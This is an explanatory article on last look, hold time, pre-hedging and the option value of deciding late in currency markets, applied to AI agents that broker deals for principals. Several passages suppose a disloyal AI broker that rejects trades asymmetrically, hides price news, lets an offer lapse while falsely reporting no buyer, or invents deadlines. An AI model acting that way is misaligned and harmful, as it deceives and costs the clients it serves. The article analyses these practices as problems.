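# Timing and last-look advantages when AI agents act as intermediaries

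## Who controls the clock when an agent trades for someone else

An intermediary stands between two parties to a deal, as an estate agent, stockbroker, currency dealer or online marketplace does. Software has done parts of this work for decades, and AI agents, programs built on large language models that can search, bargain and pay with little supervision, are now starting to do more of it. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Principals tend to watch the agent's price and fee more closely than its timing. But prices can move before a deal closes, and an intermediary that chooses when an offer goes out, when an answer comes back and when the deal becomes final can often profit from those moves.

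Latency is the delay between an event and someone's response to it. It can be microseconds between trading firms' computers. An AI agent's latency includes the time the model spends reasoning, which may be seconds or minutes.

Much of the vocabulary comes from foreign exchange. Most electronic currency trading takes place directly between dealers and their clients, not on a central exchange. Many dealers keep the right to reject a trade after the client requests it, a right known in the industry as last look.

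### Broker, market maker, mediator

What an intermediary may do with the clock depends on whom it serves. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *FX Global Code*, a set of good-practice standards from central banks and trading firms, is unusually explicit about this. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee last updated it in December 2024, and it creates no legal obligations. (Confusingly, "Principal" in the code means a dealer trading on its own account, which is nearly the reverse of the economist's usage.)

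A broker passes offers between its client and everyone else and takes no market risk. Under the code, it should seek the result the client asked for. It should also explain where it may send the order and how it will get it filled promptly and fairly. It should never pre-hedge, which means trading on knowledge of a client's request before the client's trade goes through.

A market maker quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, and it earns the spread, the gap between the two. It is the client's counterparty, so any improvement in the client's price comes at its expense. It owes the client less than a broker does. It has no duty to trade until both sides agree, and it may pre-hedge if it does so openly and without meaning to harm the client. But it should use its discretion fairly and make clear when risk passes from one side to the other.

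A mediator serves both sides at once. Its closest counterpart in the code is the interdealer broker, which arranges trades between dealers and should meet standards similar to an ordinary broker's. A mediator controls timing by choosing which side hears news first and when to close the bargaining.

An AI agent that appears to be the customer's broker can belong to the counterparty. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The borrowed agent works smoothly on its home platform, but it may steer the user toward whatever suits the platform.

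### One deal, moment by moment

Suppose an importer in Ohio has to pay a German supplier, and its agent looks for $1 million worth of euros. A market maker is streaming prices to many clients. The table follows the deal through its five moments, using the workflow in the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021), and compares last look with a firm quote, an offer that binds whoever made it as soon as someone accepts it.

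| Moment | If the quote is firm | If the market maker has last look |
|---|---|---|
| The market maker quotes a price | The market maker is exposed: any client can bind it by accepting | Nobody has committed |
| The client asks to deal | The client has committed; the market maker can still escape by withdrawing the quote in time | The client has committed; the market maker has not |
| The request arrives | Both have committed, and the deal exists | The client waits; the market maker can see how the price has moved |
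| The market maker decides | Nothing remains to decide | Acceptance commits both; refusal frees both |
| The client hears the answer | The client gets confirmation of a deal it already has | The client has a deal, or must start again at the new price |

Last look in effect reverses the parties' roles. The streamed price works as an invitation to make an offer, the client's request is the offer, and the market maker decides whether to accept it.

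If the euro rises by two basis points while the request is travelling, the market maker's price becomes a stale quote, an offer still open at a price that new information has made wrong. A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, or $100 on this trade. If the quote is firm, the market maker has to accept $1 million for euros that now cost $1,000,200.

*Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (Barzykin, 2026) models the price drift in such a gap as random, with a standard deviation of σ√τ, where σ is the currency's volatility and τ is the age of the quote. The paper's numerical example uses a volatility of 100 basis points a day and a spread of about 0.7 basis points. Assuming a 24-hour day, a quote half a second old will typically be off by 0.24 basis points, or $24 on the importer's trade. If the importer's agent is a language model that reasons for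 thirty seconds before it answers, the quote will typically be off by about 1.9 basis points, or $186, which is more than two and a half times the entire spread. Few currency dealers would leave a streamed price open that long, but shops and suppliers leave prices open for hours or days.

A market maker with last look makes two checks when it receives a trade request. The validity check covers the details of the trade and whether the client has enough credit. The price check compares the quoted price with the current one, and the market maker refuses the trade if the gap exceeds its tolerance. Because the market maker estimates the current price itself, it controls both the benchmark and the decision.

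The price check comes in two forms, and the difference matters a good deal to the importer. Say the tolerance is one basis point. Under symmetric rejection the market maker refuses after a two-point move in either direction. Under asymmetric rejection it refuses only when the move hurts it. If the euro rises, the importer loses the deal and has to buy again for $200 more. If the euro falls, the market maker accepts, and the importer has paid $200 over the going rate. (Some dealers accept in that second case but pass the better price on.)

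Hold time is any wait the market maker adds beyond what those checks need. A longer wait lets it see more of where the price is going, while the client carries the risk. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee considers any added wait contrary to the code. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority took the same position, as reported in FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*. The market maker also should not trade on what the request has revealed while the client waits. The exception is "cover and deal", in which the market maker has openly agreed to buy in the market first and pass the whole amount on to the client.

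Barzykin, who works at the bank HSBC, writes that institutions have now cut hold time to zero. This is one dealer's description, not a survey. Even if every institution has done so, the market maker still decides late, because the price can move while the request is travelling. Banning hold time therefore shortens the last look but does not eliminate it.

All of this is called deferred commitment, which means keeping the other side bound, or expecting a deal, while one's own decision stays open. It doesn't require fast computers. For example, a purchasing agent might ask three suppliers to set stock aside until Friday, promise nothing, and then pick one of them on Friday based on that week's prices. Meanwhile, the suppliers have turned other customers away. A buyer would normally have to pay for the right to wait like this, and the value of that right can be calculated.

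### Being sooner and being later

An intermediary can gain from timing in two different ways, which are easy to confuse because both depend on a price change.

A faster trader can act on someone else's stale offer before they withdraw it, a practice known as latency arbitrage or "sniping". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey by an author at the trading-technology firm AbleBlox, describes the mechanism, following the economist Eric Budish and colleagues. When public news changes what an asset is worth, every standing quote goes stale at the same instant, and the first trader to reach the exchange profits at the expense of the firms that posted the quotes. Those firms suffer adverse selection, the loss from dealing mostly with people who know more or know sooner, and they widen their spreads to cover it. A broker can do something similar to its own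 client. If the importer has left a standing instruction to buy euros at up to a certain price, and the market then falls, a disloyal broker can buy at the lower price and sell the euros to the importer at the limit price.

An intermediary that moves later can decide after the facts are in. Speed is of little use for this, because the intermediary needs the other side to keep its offer open while it waits. In the importer's deal, the market maker had that advantage. Its usual defence is that it needs last look because clients with faster connections keep sniping its quotes.

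AI agents will probably gain more from being able to wait than from speed. The stock exchange races that Aldridge reviews last microseconds, so a language model that takes seconds to respond will not win them, although it could direct faster software that does. Shahidi and colleagues point out that delay takes up a human bargainer's time and attention, whereas an agent uses only computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Their example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 over a holiday rental for summer 2027. An agent that can wait that long can keep many unfinished deals open at once, but its principal or the people on the other side may be in more of a hurry.

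### Where AI agents do this work in 2026

Shopping is the most visible use, but a person nearly always commits to the final purchase. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, similarly reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Some sites, including Amazon, block outside agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). On the selling side, assistants such as Amazon's Rufus help customers within one company's shop, which makes them bowling-shoe agents in the sense above.

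Business procurement would give an agent more freedom to keep suppliers waiting. In September 2025, Shahidi and colleagues listed it among the markets where agents could help, because comparing suppliers takes so much effort, but they were describing a possible future use.

Protocols for agents to pay each other are further along. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main ones as they stood early in the year. They rated the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, the most mature, with a live deployment. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase started, had early adopters, and several others were drafts or research proposals. Under x402, the seller's server sends a price, the buyer's agent signs a payment, and a third party settles it. The server hands over the goods only after settlement, so the seller moves last, once the buyer has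 committed.

Published work on AI agents in financial trading is mostly research. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, an agent made trading decisions that researchers tested on past data, in simulation, on a benchmark or in live markets. Only 47 of the 80 documented how orders would execute, so it is hard to know what delay the other 33 assumed. The studies don't show how many firms let such agents trade real money, and firms have little reason to publish that.

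Mediation is the least developed use, and its design most explicitly gives the mediator the last decision. On the blockchain platform Virtuals, as Mao and colleagues describe it, two agents agree terms and place the payment and the goods in escrow. Once both sides have committed, a separate evaluator agent judges whether the goods meet the terms and either releases the payment or returns it. A newer protocol from the crypto exchange OKX has a Broker that keeps the record of the deal, checks the buyer's credentials and submits the payment, though its escrow and dispute procedures were still to come. Many deals between agents have had no such third party. The proposal for a related Ethereum standard cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on Virtuals without escrow or verification. AI agents have also traded on people's behalf in experiments such as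 Anthropic's Project Deal.

### Four views

People who have thought about late decisions disagree about what is wrong with them, or whether anything is.

Some see late refusal as fair protection for the broker. *Foreign exchange markets with last look* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton, 2019) found that, in a model with a single trading venue, brokers quote lower spreads when they can refuse loss-making trades. Others see it as an option taken from the client. *The role of last look in foreign exchange markets*, from NBIM, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, analyses it as an option contract that leaves investors unsure whether their trades will go through, but grants that it reduces latency arbitrage. Budish and his colleagues would blame the market's rules, because continuous trading rewards whoever arrives first and so creates the stale-quote problem that last look is supposed to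 solve. A fourth view focuses on the agent's loyalty and holds that a broker who delays a client's trade betrays the client, whatever the effect on spreads, even if the same delay would be acceptable from a market maker trading for itself.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. Do the automated intermediaries that already have this power use it against the people they deal with? Do AI agents use it when nobody has told them to? Can principals detect this from the records they get? Would binding offers solve the problem, with drawbacks that both sides could tolerate?

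## What the right to decide late is worth

The importer in Ohio still needs $1 million worth of euros. An exporter in Michigan wants dollars, because its German customer has just paid it in euros. An AI broker stands between them. Its terms let it either introduce the two companies for a fee or buy the exporter's euros, sell them to the importer and keep the difference. At eight in the morning, the euros are worth exactly $1 million, and the exporter offers to sell at that price until nine. The importer has to pay its supplier by the end of the day.

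A broker that matched the two customers immediately might earn $35, half of the 0.7-basis-point spread in the earlier example. It could earn considerably more from them by changing the timing.

### Ways to profit from the clock

The simplest way to use this right is last look with asymmetric rejection. The broker quotes the importer $1,000,035 for the euros, which it plans to buy in the market. After the importer accepts, the broker watches the market price before confirming. If the cost of the euros rises to $1,000,200, the broker refuses the trade and avoids a loss of $165. If the cost falls to $999,800, the broker confirms and earns $235.

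A broker can also gain by passing on news late. Suppose the euro slips at 8:10 and the exporter, worried about a further fall, cuts its price to $999,800. If the broker tells the importer at once, the importer saves $200. If the broker first lets the importer agree to pay $1,000,000, it can buy at the new price, sell at the old one and keep the $200. This works only while the importer can't see the exporter's messages and isn't watching the market. Even a broker that can't keep the difference may have a reason to delay, if one side pays it more than the other and gains from hearing first.

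The exporter's offer lasts an hour, and that time is valuable to the broker. The broker can hold the offer back from the importer and look for other buyers. If by 8:55 the euro has risen and someone will pay $1,000,800, the broker accepts the exporter's offer at $1,000,000 and resells the euros. If the euro has fallen, the broker lets the offer lapse and reports that it found no buyer, whether or not that is true. The exporter has kept its euros off the market for an hour and received nothing for it.

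Some of the profit doesn't depend on the market price. Say the importer tells the broker at eight that it will pay up to $1,000,100, which is $100 more than the exporter will accept. The broker could match them immediately and keep the $100. But the importer's payment is due in the afternoon, so its limit will probably rise during the day, and the exporter may need dollars for its payroll. By three o'clock the importer might pay $1,000,600 and the exporter might accept $999,900, so a broker that waits until then keeps $700. In effect it has charged both companies for their impatience, which its own delay made worse. The broker risks losing the trade if either company finds another deal first, so waiting suits a broker that knows how urgently each side needs to trade, as an AI agent often will because its principal has told it.

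The broker can also invent a deadline, telling the importer that the exporter's offer runs out in five minutes so that the importer accepts without asking anyone else for a price. Or it can choose a real deadline to its advantage. US jobs figures come out at 8:30 in the morning and often move the dollar. If the exporter's offer expires at 8:31 instead of 8:29, the broker sees the figures before it has to decide.

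Stevenson (2016), in *The Value of Millisecond Expiry Options in Spot Foreign Exchange Markets*, compared currency dealers' spreads just before the US jobs report of December 2015. Spreads widened on markets with firm quotes, where dealers risked having to trade at a stale price, but narrowed on markets with last look. Stevenson's explanation is that dealers with last look wanted to attract requests just before the news so that they could decide on them just after it. This is only one release, but the narrowing is hard to explain if the right to decide late only protects dealers, because a dealer that wanted only protection would have had no reason to compete for trades at such a risky time.

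### Trading on the request before answering it

When the importer asks for a price, the broker learns that someone is about to buy euros, and it can buy first. On a $1 million order this is worth almost nothing, because an order of that size hardly moves the market. On a $500 million order, the broker could buy $100 million worth of euros for itself, pushing the price up by one basis point, and then quote the importer the new price. The importer would pay $50,000 more. The broker would make $10,000 on the euros it already holds, and the other $40,000 would go to whoever sells the remaining $400 million worth.

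Whether a dealer may trade on a client's expected order before the client commits depends largely on the purpose. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Commentary on Principle 11 and the role of pre-hedging* (2021) defines pre-hedging as managing the risk of an order that the dealer expects from a client, in a way meant to benefit the client. If the client asks for a firm quote, any related trading between the request and the client's acceptance counts as pre-hedging. After acceptance it is ordinary hedging, because the dealer now owns the risk. Early trading that is not meant to benefit the client or the working of the market breaches the FX Global Code and may be illegal front-running.

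There is a reasonable case for pre-hedging. A dealer that quotes a firm price for a very large amount takes on a large risk as soon as the client accepts. If it can buy part of the amount beforehand, it spreads its purchases over a longer time and learns how much is for sale, so it may be able to offer a better price. The committee expects pre-hedging to be the exception, used for orders big enough to move the market. It also concedes that intent is hard to show and that some clients doubt they benefit.

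Two of the committee's scenarios show when a dealer may trade on a client's request before a deal is agreed. In the first, a client asks for a firm price on 5 billion euros against dollars, and the dealer trades some of that amount, anticipating that it will win the order. The committee accepts this if both sides understand what to expect. In the second, a client asks for a price to sell a large amount of euros for Mexican pesos. The dealer already holds a position that will lose money if the peso rises, and it sells that position before answering. The committee considers this contrary to the code because it protects the dealer without benefiting the client.

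Securities regulators have moved toward the same test. In November 2025 their international organisation, IOSCO, published a final definition of pre-hedging, summarised by the law firm CMS. It covers a dealer that trades on its own account, in the same or a related instrument, after learning of a client's expected transaction and before the client has agreed to the terms. The dealer must be trading to manage the risk of that transaction and must intend to benefit the client. The draft definition from a year earlier did not mention the client's benefit. IOSCO also recommends that dealers seek the client's consent at the start of the relationship, though each country's regulator can decide whether to adopt any of this.

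A broker acting purely as an agent takes no market risk, so it has no such excuse. The AI broker in the example can act either as an agent or on its own account, and the importer would need to know which the broker was doing when it bought.

Asking several dealers for a price is the usual way to keep each of them honest, but it can make this problem worse. In IOSCO's consultation of November 2024, some firms worried that several dealers would each buy in advance of an order that only one of them could win. Their combined buying would make the order look larger than it was and push the price further. The dealer that buys first may also gain an advantage over its rivals, because they base their quotes on a price that it has already moved. An AI agent can ask fifty dealers about as easily as three, so a principal that wants the best price may well have it ask many dealers, which could make the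 price worse. The sums can be large. Westpac, a bank, planned to trade up to half the risk of a A$12 billion interest-rate swap in advance, when each basis point cost its client about A$4.7 million, according to ASIC's *Court declares Westpac engaged in unconscionable conduct for interest rate swap*.

Trading early is most profitable when the dealer can also refuse late. NBIM describes a dealer that receives a request, tries to cover it at a good price during the last-look wait, accepts if it succeeds and refuses if it fails. A dealer that did this every time would never lose. It also still knows what the client wants after refusing. A fund that needs foreign currency to pay for an asset will soon ask again, and NBIM would expect less competitive quotes the second time.

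### Pricing the right to refuse

The broker can refuse late, hold the exporter's offer, or set a deadline that falls after the news. In each case the other side commits, the price moves, and then the broker decides, so a single formula covers all three. Barzykin derives it within a larger model of currency dealing, but the basic case takes only a few lines.

Let d be the half-spread, the amount a dealer earns on a trade if the price stays still. Let Y be the price move during the delay, counted as positive when it favours the dealer and negative when it hurts. A completed trade then earns d + Y. Assume that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation

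v = s√t

where s is the volatility per day and t is the delay in days. The square root is there because random ups and downs partly cancel, so a wait four times as long only doubles the typical move.

A dealer with a firm quote has to complete every trade. Good and bad price moves average to zero, so the dealer earns d per request.

A dealer free to refuse completes the trade only when d + Y is positive, and otherwise earns nothing. To find its average earnings, write Y as v times Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The dealer accepts whenever Z is greater than −d/v. Its earnings have two parts:

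- It collects the half-spread on the trades it accepts. The chance of acceptance is Φ(d/v), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. This part is worth d·Φ(d/v).
- It also keeps the price moves on those trades, and they are favourable on average because it has thrown out the worst ones. Averaging Z over all requests, with a zero for each refusal, means integrating z·φ(z) from −d/v upward, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The slope of φ(z) is −z·φ(z), so the integral comes to φ(−d/v), which equals φ(d/v) because the curve is symmetric. This part is worth v·φ(d/v).

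The dealer therefore earns, per request,

v·φ(d/v) + d·Φ(d/v)

and subtracting the d that a firm quote would earn leaves the value of the right to refuse:

v·φ(d/v) − d·Φ(−d/v)

This is also the average loss that the dealer escapes by refusing, spread over all requests.

The volatility and spread in Barzykin's example give an s of 100 basis points a day and a d of 0.35 basis points. At a delay of half a second, v is 0.2406 basis points and d/v is about 1.455. The bell curve's height at that point is 0.1384, and the chance of refusal is 0.0728. The right to refuse is therefore worth 0.2406 × 0.1384 − 0.35 × 0.0728 = 0.0078 basis points, or 78 cents on $1 million. The table gives the results for other delays.

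| Delay | Typical move, in basis points | Requests refused | Gain to the dealer per $1 million | Cost to the client per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.06% | less than 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.24 | 7% | $0.78 | $3.33 |
| 10 seconds | 1.08 | 37% | $28 | $41 |
| 1 minute | 2.6 | 45% | $89 | $104 |
| 5 minutes | 5.9 | 48% | $218 | $235 |
| 1 hour | 20.4 | 49% | $797 | $814 |

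The first row agrees with Barzykin's fuller model, in which the dealer has no reason to refuse any trade at these settings if the delay is at most a tenth of a second.

The last column assumes that a refused client immediately buys again at the new price and the same spread. The client's cost is higher than the dealer's gain because the dealer gives up the half-spread it would have earned, and the client pays that half-spread to somebody else. At half a second, the client loses more than four times what the dealer gains. The true cost may be higher still. *Foreign exchange markets with last look* also lists the trouble of returning to the market, the harm from not getting a trade when one is needed, and possible exposure to front-running.

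### Slow deals

The half-spread protects the dealer against small price moves. In a tenth of a second the price almost never moves far enough to wipe it out, so the right to refuse is nearly worthless. The right adds about 8% to the dealer's earnings when the typical move equals the half-spread, which in this example takes just over a second, and about 350% when the typical move is ten times the half-spread.

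This is why the value at first grows faster than the delay. Going from half a second to ten seconds makes the wait 20 times as long and the right to refuse 35 times as valuable. For longer delays, the value grows roughly with the square root of the delay, so waiting four hours is worth about twice as much as waiting one. With a one-hour delay, the right to refuse is worth about 23 times the $35 that the dealer would earn from an honest trade.

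So last look became controversial in markets where it is worth very little per trade and matters because there are so many trades. But an AI broker that spends an hour negotiating will earn far more from timing than from its fee if it can keep its customers committed while it remains uncommitted itself. Even the right to wait thirty seconds, which a language model might spend on reasoning, is worth $58.

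These figures apply to a market with a very thin spread, though. The right to decide late matters more when price moves are large relative to the margin. Suppose a supplier of machine parts has a 5% margin, and the cost of the parts is as volatile as the euro in the example. If the supplier could wait a week before confirming a $1 million order, the right to refuse would add only about $300 to a margin of $50,000. Late decisions are worth most where margins are thin, prices move quickly and deals take a long time to close. Problems therefore seem more likely in currency, freight, energy and crypto-assets than in goods such as office furniture.

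### If refusing has a price, or requests carry news

The formula assumes that refusing a trade costs the dealer nothing. In practice, clients respond to refusals by taking their business elsewhere. Barzykin's model includes this response, which makes its dealers refuse less often. Stevenson reported in 2016 that clients typically expected dealers to fill 60% to 85% of requests, which forced dealers to accept some trades at a loss.

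Suppose that each refusal costs the dealer $35 in future business, as much as one ordinary trade earns. The dealer will then refuse only when the trade would lose more than $35, so d plus $35 replaces d in the formula for the value of refusing. That value falls from 78 cents to about one cent at half a second, from $28 to $17 at ten seconds, and from $797 to $780 at an hour. Reputation can keep a fast dealer honest because the dealer gains so little from each refusal. It will do little to restrain a slow broker unless the customers it disappoints would otherwise have brought it a lot more business, which customers in a one-off deal would not.

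The other assumption is that requests do not predict prices, but some clients ask to deal because they have seen the price move. If the price moves against the dealer by an average of 0.1 basis points after a request, the dealer earns $25 on a firm quote instead of $35. The right to refuse after half a second is then worth $1.86, more than twice as much as before. The right is therefore worth more to a dealer with well-informed clients, which is the core of the argument that last look is fair protection.

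That argument is easier to test with symmetric rejection. Suppose the dealer refuses the trade after any price move larger than the half-spread, whichever side it favours. With uninformed clients and a half-second delay, it earns about $30 per request, less than the $35 from a firm quote, because it now rejects its most profitable trades as well as its least profitable ones. Barzykin notes that under some conditions the benefit of rejection can disappear. A dealer that rejects symmetrically gives up the profit from chance moves, so it has a reason to refuse trades only if its clients know more than it does.

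A steady volatility of 100 basis points a day is also too low for many of the moments when clients make requests. Stevenson measured how volatile prices had been just before each request in a record of real requests. The average was 104% a year, or roughly 540 basis points a day. At a delay of 0.2 seconds, that raises the value of the right to refuse from about 6 cents to about $18 per $1 million. Under Stevenson's own method, which leaves out the cushion of the half-spread, each extra second of waiting adds about $106. Stevenson acknowledges that the estimates may be somewhat high, because the burst of movement that prompted a request may be over by the time the dealer decides. Still, the table's values are probably too low for clients who tend to trade when markets are busy.

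### The same option in other hands

A firm offer also creates an option, but the other side holds it. Copeland and Galai's *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (1983) treats a market maker's quotes as options written to traders who know more than it does. Wei's *Anticipations of Foreign Exchange Volatility and Bid-Ask Spreads* (1994) describes the price at which a dealer will sell as a call option, the right to buy at a fixed price, and the price at which it will buy as a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. The dealer gives both options away free and expects to lose money on them, so it makes up the loss from customers like the importer, who trade for ordinary business reasons.

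In the basic model the two options have the same value. Someone who holds a firm offer and uses it only if the price has moved past the half-spread d gains the size of the move minus d. Upward and downward moves are equally likely, so the average gain is again v·φ(d/v) − d·Φ(−d/v). The dealer's column in the table therefore also gives the cost of leaving a firm offer open when the holder can wait until the last moment. Wei considered quotes that a dealer had to honour for between ten seconds and five minutes, for which the cost runs from $28 to $218 on each side of the quote. Wei found that spreads on four currencies from 1983 to 1990 widened when traders expected more volatility, though by less than an option model predicted.

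The exporter's offer was more generous than a dealer's quote because it priced the euros at their market value, with no half-spread. With d at zero, the formula gives about $814 for the hour. That is the average value of the option the broker received by holding the offer while it looked for other buyers, though the exporter thought it was asking for a $35 service.

Last look transfers the option from the client to the dealer. *Foreign exchange markets with last look* describes this as a kind of charge, in which brokers let clients trade on stale quotes and, in return, reject some of their trades. NBIM argues that when rejection is asymmetric, the client should get narrower spreads and larger amounts on offer as compensation for the option it gives up.

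If dealers do pay in this way, the advertised price can be very misleading. With ten seconds to decide and no penalty for refusing, a dealer could offer the importer its euros for $17 less than they are worth and still earn an average of $35 per request by refusing 56% of the time. With an hour to decide, it could advertise a price about $3,500 below the market and confirm roughly one request in 24. A principal that tells its agent to find the lowest price, without asking how often dealers confirm trades at that price, will be drawn to these offers.

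Unless the two sides commit at the same instant, one of them holds the option. The terms of the offer determine which side holds it, for how long and at what price. If the exporter had left its offer open for one minute instead of an hour, it would have given away about $105 instead of $814. It could also have charged the broker for the full hour, as a seller of currency options would. Or it could have made its price subject to confirmation, which would have given the exporter the last look and left the broker waiting.

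## The view that late refusal is fair protection

Dealers who defend last look object to calling it a prize. They argue that clients who ask for a trade just after the price has moved often do so because it moved, and that a dealer that couldn't refuse them would have to cover the losses by charging other clients more.

### One price in twenty places

Currency trading comes to more than $9 trillion a day, according to Nordstrom (2025) in *The FX Market Structure's Ever-Evolving Landscape*. A New York Fed official called it "increasingly decentralised", as reported in The Full FX's *NY Fed's Neal Sees Shifting FX Dynamics*. The most common currencies may trade on more than 20 electronic venues, and large dealers also stream prices directly to clients. *Foreign exchange markets with last look* explains that one dealer can therefore have thousands of live prices at once.

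When news arrives, the dealer has to change every copy of its price. A fast trader only needs to find the copy that changes last, so a dealer can update almost every copy quickly and still lose money.

A dealer can also end up selling more than it intended. A dealer willing to sell 5 million euros may offer 5 million on each of ten venues, planning to change the other nine prices once somebody buys. A trader who buys on all ten at once gets 50 million euros at the price quoted for 5 million. Traders call this "spraying" or "spamming". The trader saves money because a dealer would have quoted a wider spread for the full 50 million. The dealer then has to buy euros in a hurry, possibly alongside other dealers in the same position, and the price tends to rise as they buy.

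*Despite Controversy, Last Look in FX Is Here to Last* (Golden, 2022) collected the dealers' arguments. Hugh Whelan of the trading platform EBS Direct said that last look allows timely checks on credit, price and inventory when a dealer with limited stock shows one price to many clients. Eric Donovan of the broker StoneX called it a defence against "predatory trade flows". He expected spreads to widen without it, even for clients who are rarely refused. He also argued that clients can protect themselves, as StoneX does by watching a new dealer's refusals from the first day and leaving quickly if they are not close to zero.

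The ECB's *The Role of Last Look in FX Markets* (2016), a set of slides for an industry group, adds that last look reduces uncertainty about the price, though it makes clients less sure that a trade will happen.

### How slow clients pay for fast ones

*Foreign exchange markets with last look* quantifies this argument with a three-step model. First, a broker posts a quote. Then the price moves and a trader deals. Finally, the price moves again and the broker decides whether to accept the trade. Each price move has a standard deviation of σ.

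Fast traders see every price change. They trade only when the market has moved by more than the full spread, Δ, which lets them buy at the old price and immediately sell at the new one. Slow traders trade for their own reasons at whatever price they see, which in the main example is up to date 80% of the time. Their out-of-date prices help the broker as often as they hurt it, so the broker earns Δ on average when a slow trader buys and later sells.

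The broker can't tell the two kinds apart. With firm quotes, it loses on average

2σ·φ(Δ/σ) − 2Δ·Φ(−Δ/σ)

to each fast trader. This is the earlier option formula with the full spread in place of the half-spread, doubled because the price can move either way. Competition drives the broker's profit to zero. If a share α of traders are fast, the spread must therefore satisfy

(1 − α)·Δ = α·[2σ·φ(Δ/σ) − 2Δ·Φ(−Δ/σ)]

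When α is small, the spread is close to 0.8ασ. Slow clients pay the whole cost of the snipers, roughly in proportion to how many snipers there are. If 15% of traders are fast and σ is one basis point, the spread is about $12 per $1 million.

With last look, the broker refuses a trade if the price has moved against it by more than some threshold by the third moment. It keeps every trade where the price has moved in its favour, so the rejection is asymmetric. A stricter threshold catches more snipers and allows a tighter spread, and a strict enough one brings the spread to zero. But the broker also refuses trades from ordinary clients who happened to deal at a lucky moment. As the threshold tightens, more of the refused trades come from ordinary clients.

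In the example, a threshold of 2.49σ is best for slow clients and cuts the spread from $12 to $6.50. Their gain is smaller than that because, by the model's formulas, they also lose about 2% of their requests, including their most profitable ones. If each refusal costs the client half the threshold, or about $125, its total cost is $11.30, a saving of 6%. The saving disappears if a refusal costs more than about $160. A refused client that buys again immediately pays at least $249 more than the price it had accepted, so a client that must have its euros that day may well do better with firm quotes.

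Last look works best when prices have momentum. In that case, a sniper who profits from the first move tends to profit from the second, which makes the trade easy to identify. Spraying creates this momentum, because the brokers' hurried buying keeps pushing the price the same way. When prices tend to bounce back, the later price is a poor guide to who was sniping, and spreads have to be wider.

When there are two venues, the one with last look doesn't always have the tighter quotes. In one example, 1,000 traders start out evenly split between a venue with last look, where 25% are fast, and one without, where 15% are. Traders then switch venues if the gain exceeds the cost. With a threshold of 4σ, the last-look venue ends up with the wider spread, $16 against $15, because it still has the larger share of fast traders. With a stricter threshold of 3.5σ, more fast traders leave, and its spread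 is $13 against $17 at the other venue. If switching costs are low, only one venue survives, usually the one with last look.

### Does symmetry protect the client?

*Last look* (Oomen, 2017) compares symmetric and asymmetric last-look designs within one framework. The designs also differ in how far the dealer passes price changes on to the client. Oomen has been global co-head of electronic spot currency trading at Deutsche Bank, so the comparison comes from a dealer's side of the market.

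One finding is that the design of last look determines how likely a trade is to fail, but need not change what the client pays overall. A client may get a tight spread with many refusals or a wider spread with few, and the total cost can be the same. This weakens both the charge that last look is simply a tax and dealers' claim that it saves clients money.

The other finding is that the difference between symmetric and asymmetric designs fades for clients who snipe, trading with whichever dealer's quote is out of date. This is probably because prices rarely move far in the dealer's favour when it faces such a client, so a symmetric rule makes it refuse few additional trades. The outcome then depends on whether the dealer must refuse the trade or can offer it at a revised price. Symmetry mostly protects clients who don't snipe, the ones last look is supposed to help.

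### Choosing the price and the tolerance together

In the earlier model, the venue sets the brokers' threshold. Barzykin models a dealer that chooses its threshold and quotes together. Wider quotes bring fewer requests, and the dealer dislikes holding a large position. Some clients are well informed, so the price moves against the dealer by an average of 0.1 basis points between its quote and the client's request.

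Refusing requests isn't profitable for the dealer at delays of up to 100 milliseconds. At longer delays, the dealer starts to refuse and also quotes tighter spreads. A request is worth more to a dealer that can turn down unprofitable ones, so the dealer has a reason to attract more requests by tightening its spreads.

Barzykin then compares an unrestricted dealer with one that follows a fair rule from Oomen's work. Under the fair rule, the dealer sets a tolerance and refuses the trade if the price has moved against it by more than the tolerance. If the price has moved in its favour by more than the tolerance, it accepts and gives the client the excess. The table shows the results for a one-second delay, which is deliberately long for this market. The dealer's score is its profit minus a penalty for risky positions.

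| Rule | Quoted spread, in basis points | Requests refused | Dealer's score | Client's cost per $1 million if a second request succeeds | Client's cost if every request has the same chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm quotes | 0.89 | None | 195.1 | $45 | $45 |
| Unrestricted refusal | 0.53 | 33% | 201.7 | $42 | $50 |
| Fair rule | 0.71 | 17% | 199.4 | $45 | $47 |

We calculated the last two columns, which are not Barzykin's, from the same settings. We added half the quoted spread to the average price move that a refused client suffers, then subtracted any rebate. The results leave out the trouble of asking again.

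Unrestricted refusal lowers the half-spread from about $45 to $27, which appears to save the client $18. The client actually saves $2 if its second request goes through, and loses $5 if it has to keep asking dealers who refuse just as often. The fair rule gives the dealer about two thirds of the benefit of unrestricted refusal with half as many refusals, but the client still does no better than it would with firm quotes.

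The dealer's own gain is modest. It would score 235.4 without informed clients, and they lower its score by about 40 points when its quotes are firm. Unrestricted refusal recovers fewer than seven of those points.

Even a mild loss of business makes the dealer refuse less often. If an unrestricted dealer would lose 18% of its requests by refusing everything, it cuts its refusals from 33% to 6%, and its spread widens to 0.80 basis points.

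As a side effect, however, a dealer with a poor record quotes tighter spreads, which attract new requests and so dilute its past refusals. It also refuses more often, because it has less to lose from another refusal. The best price a client sees may therefore come from the dealer least likely to honour it.

### When the slow party is a language model

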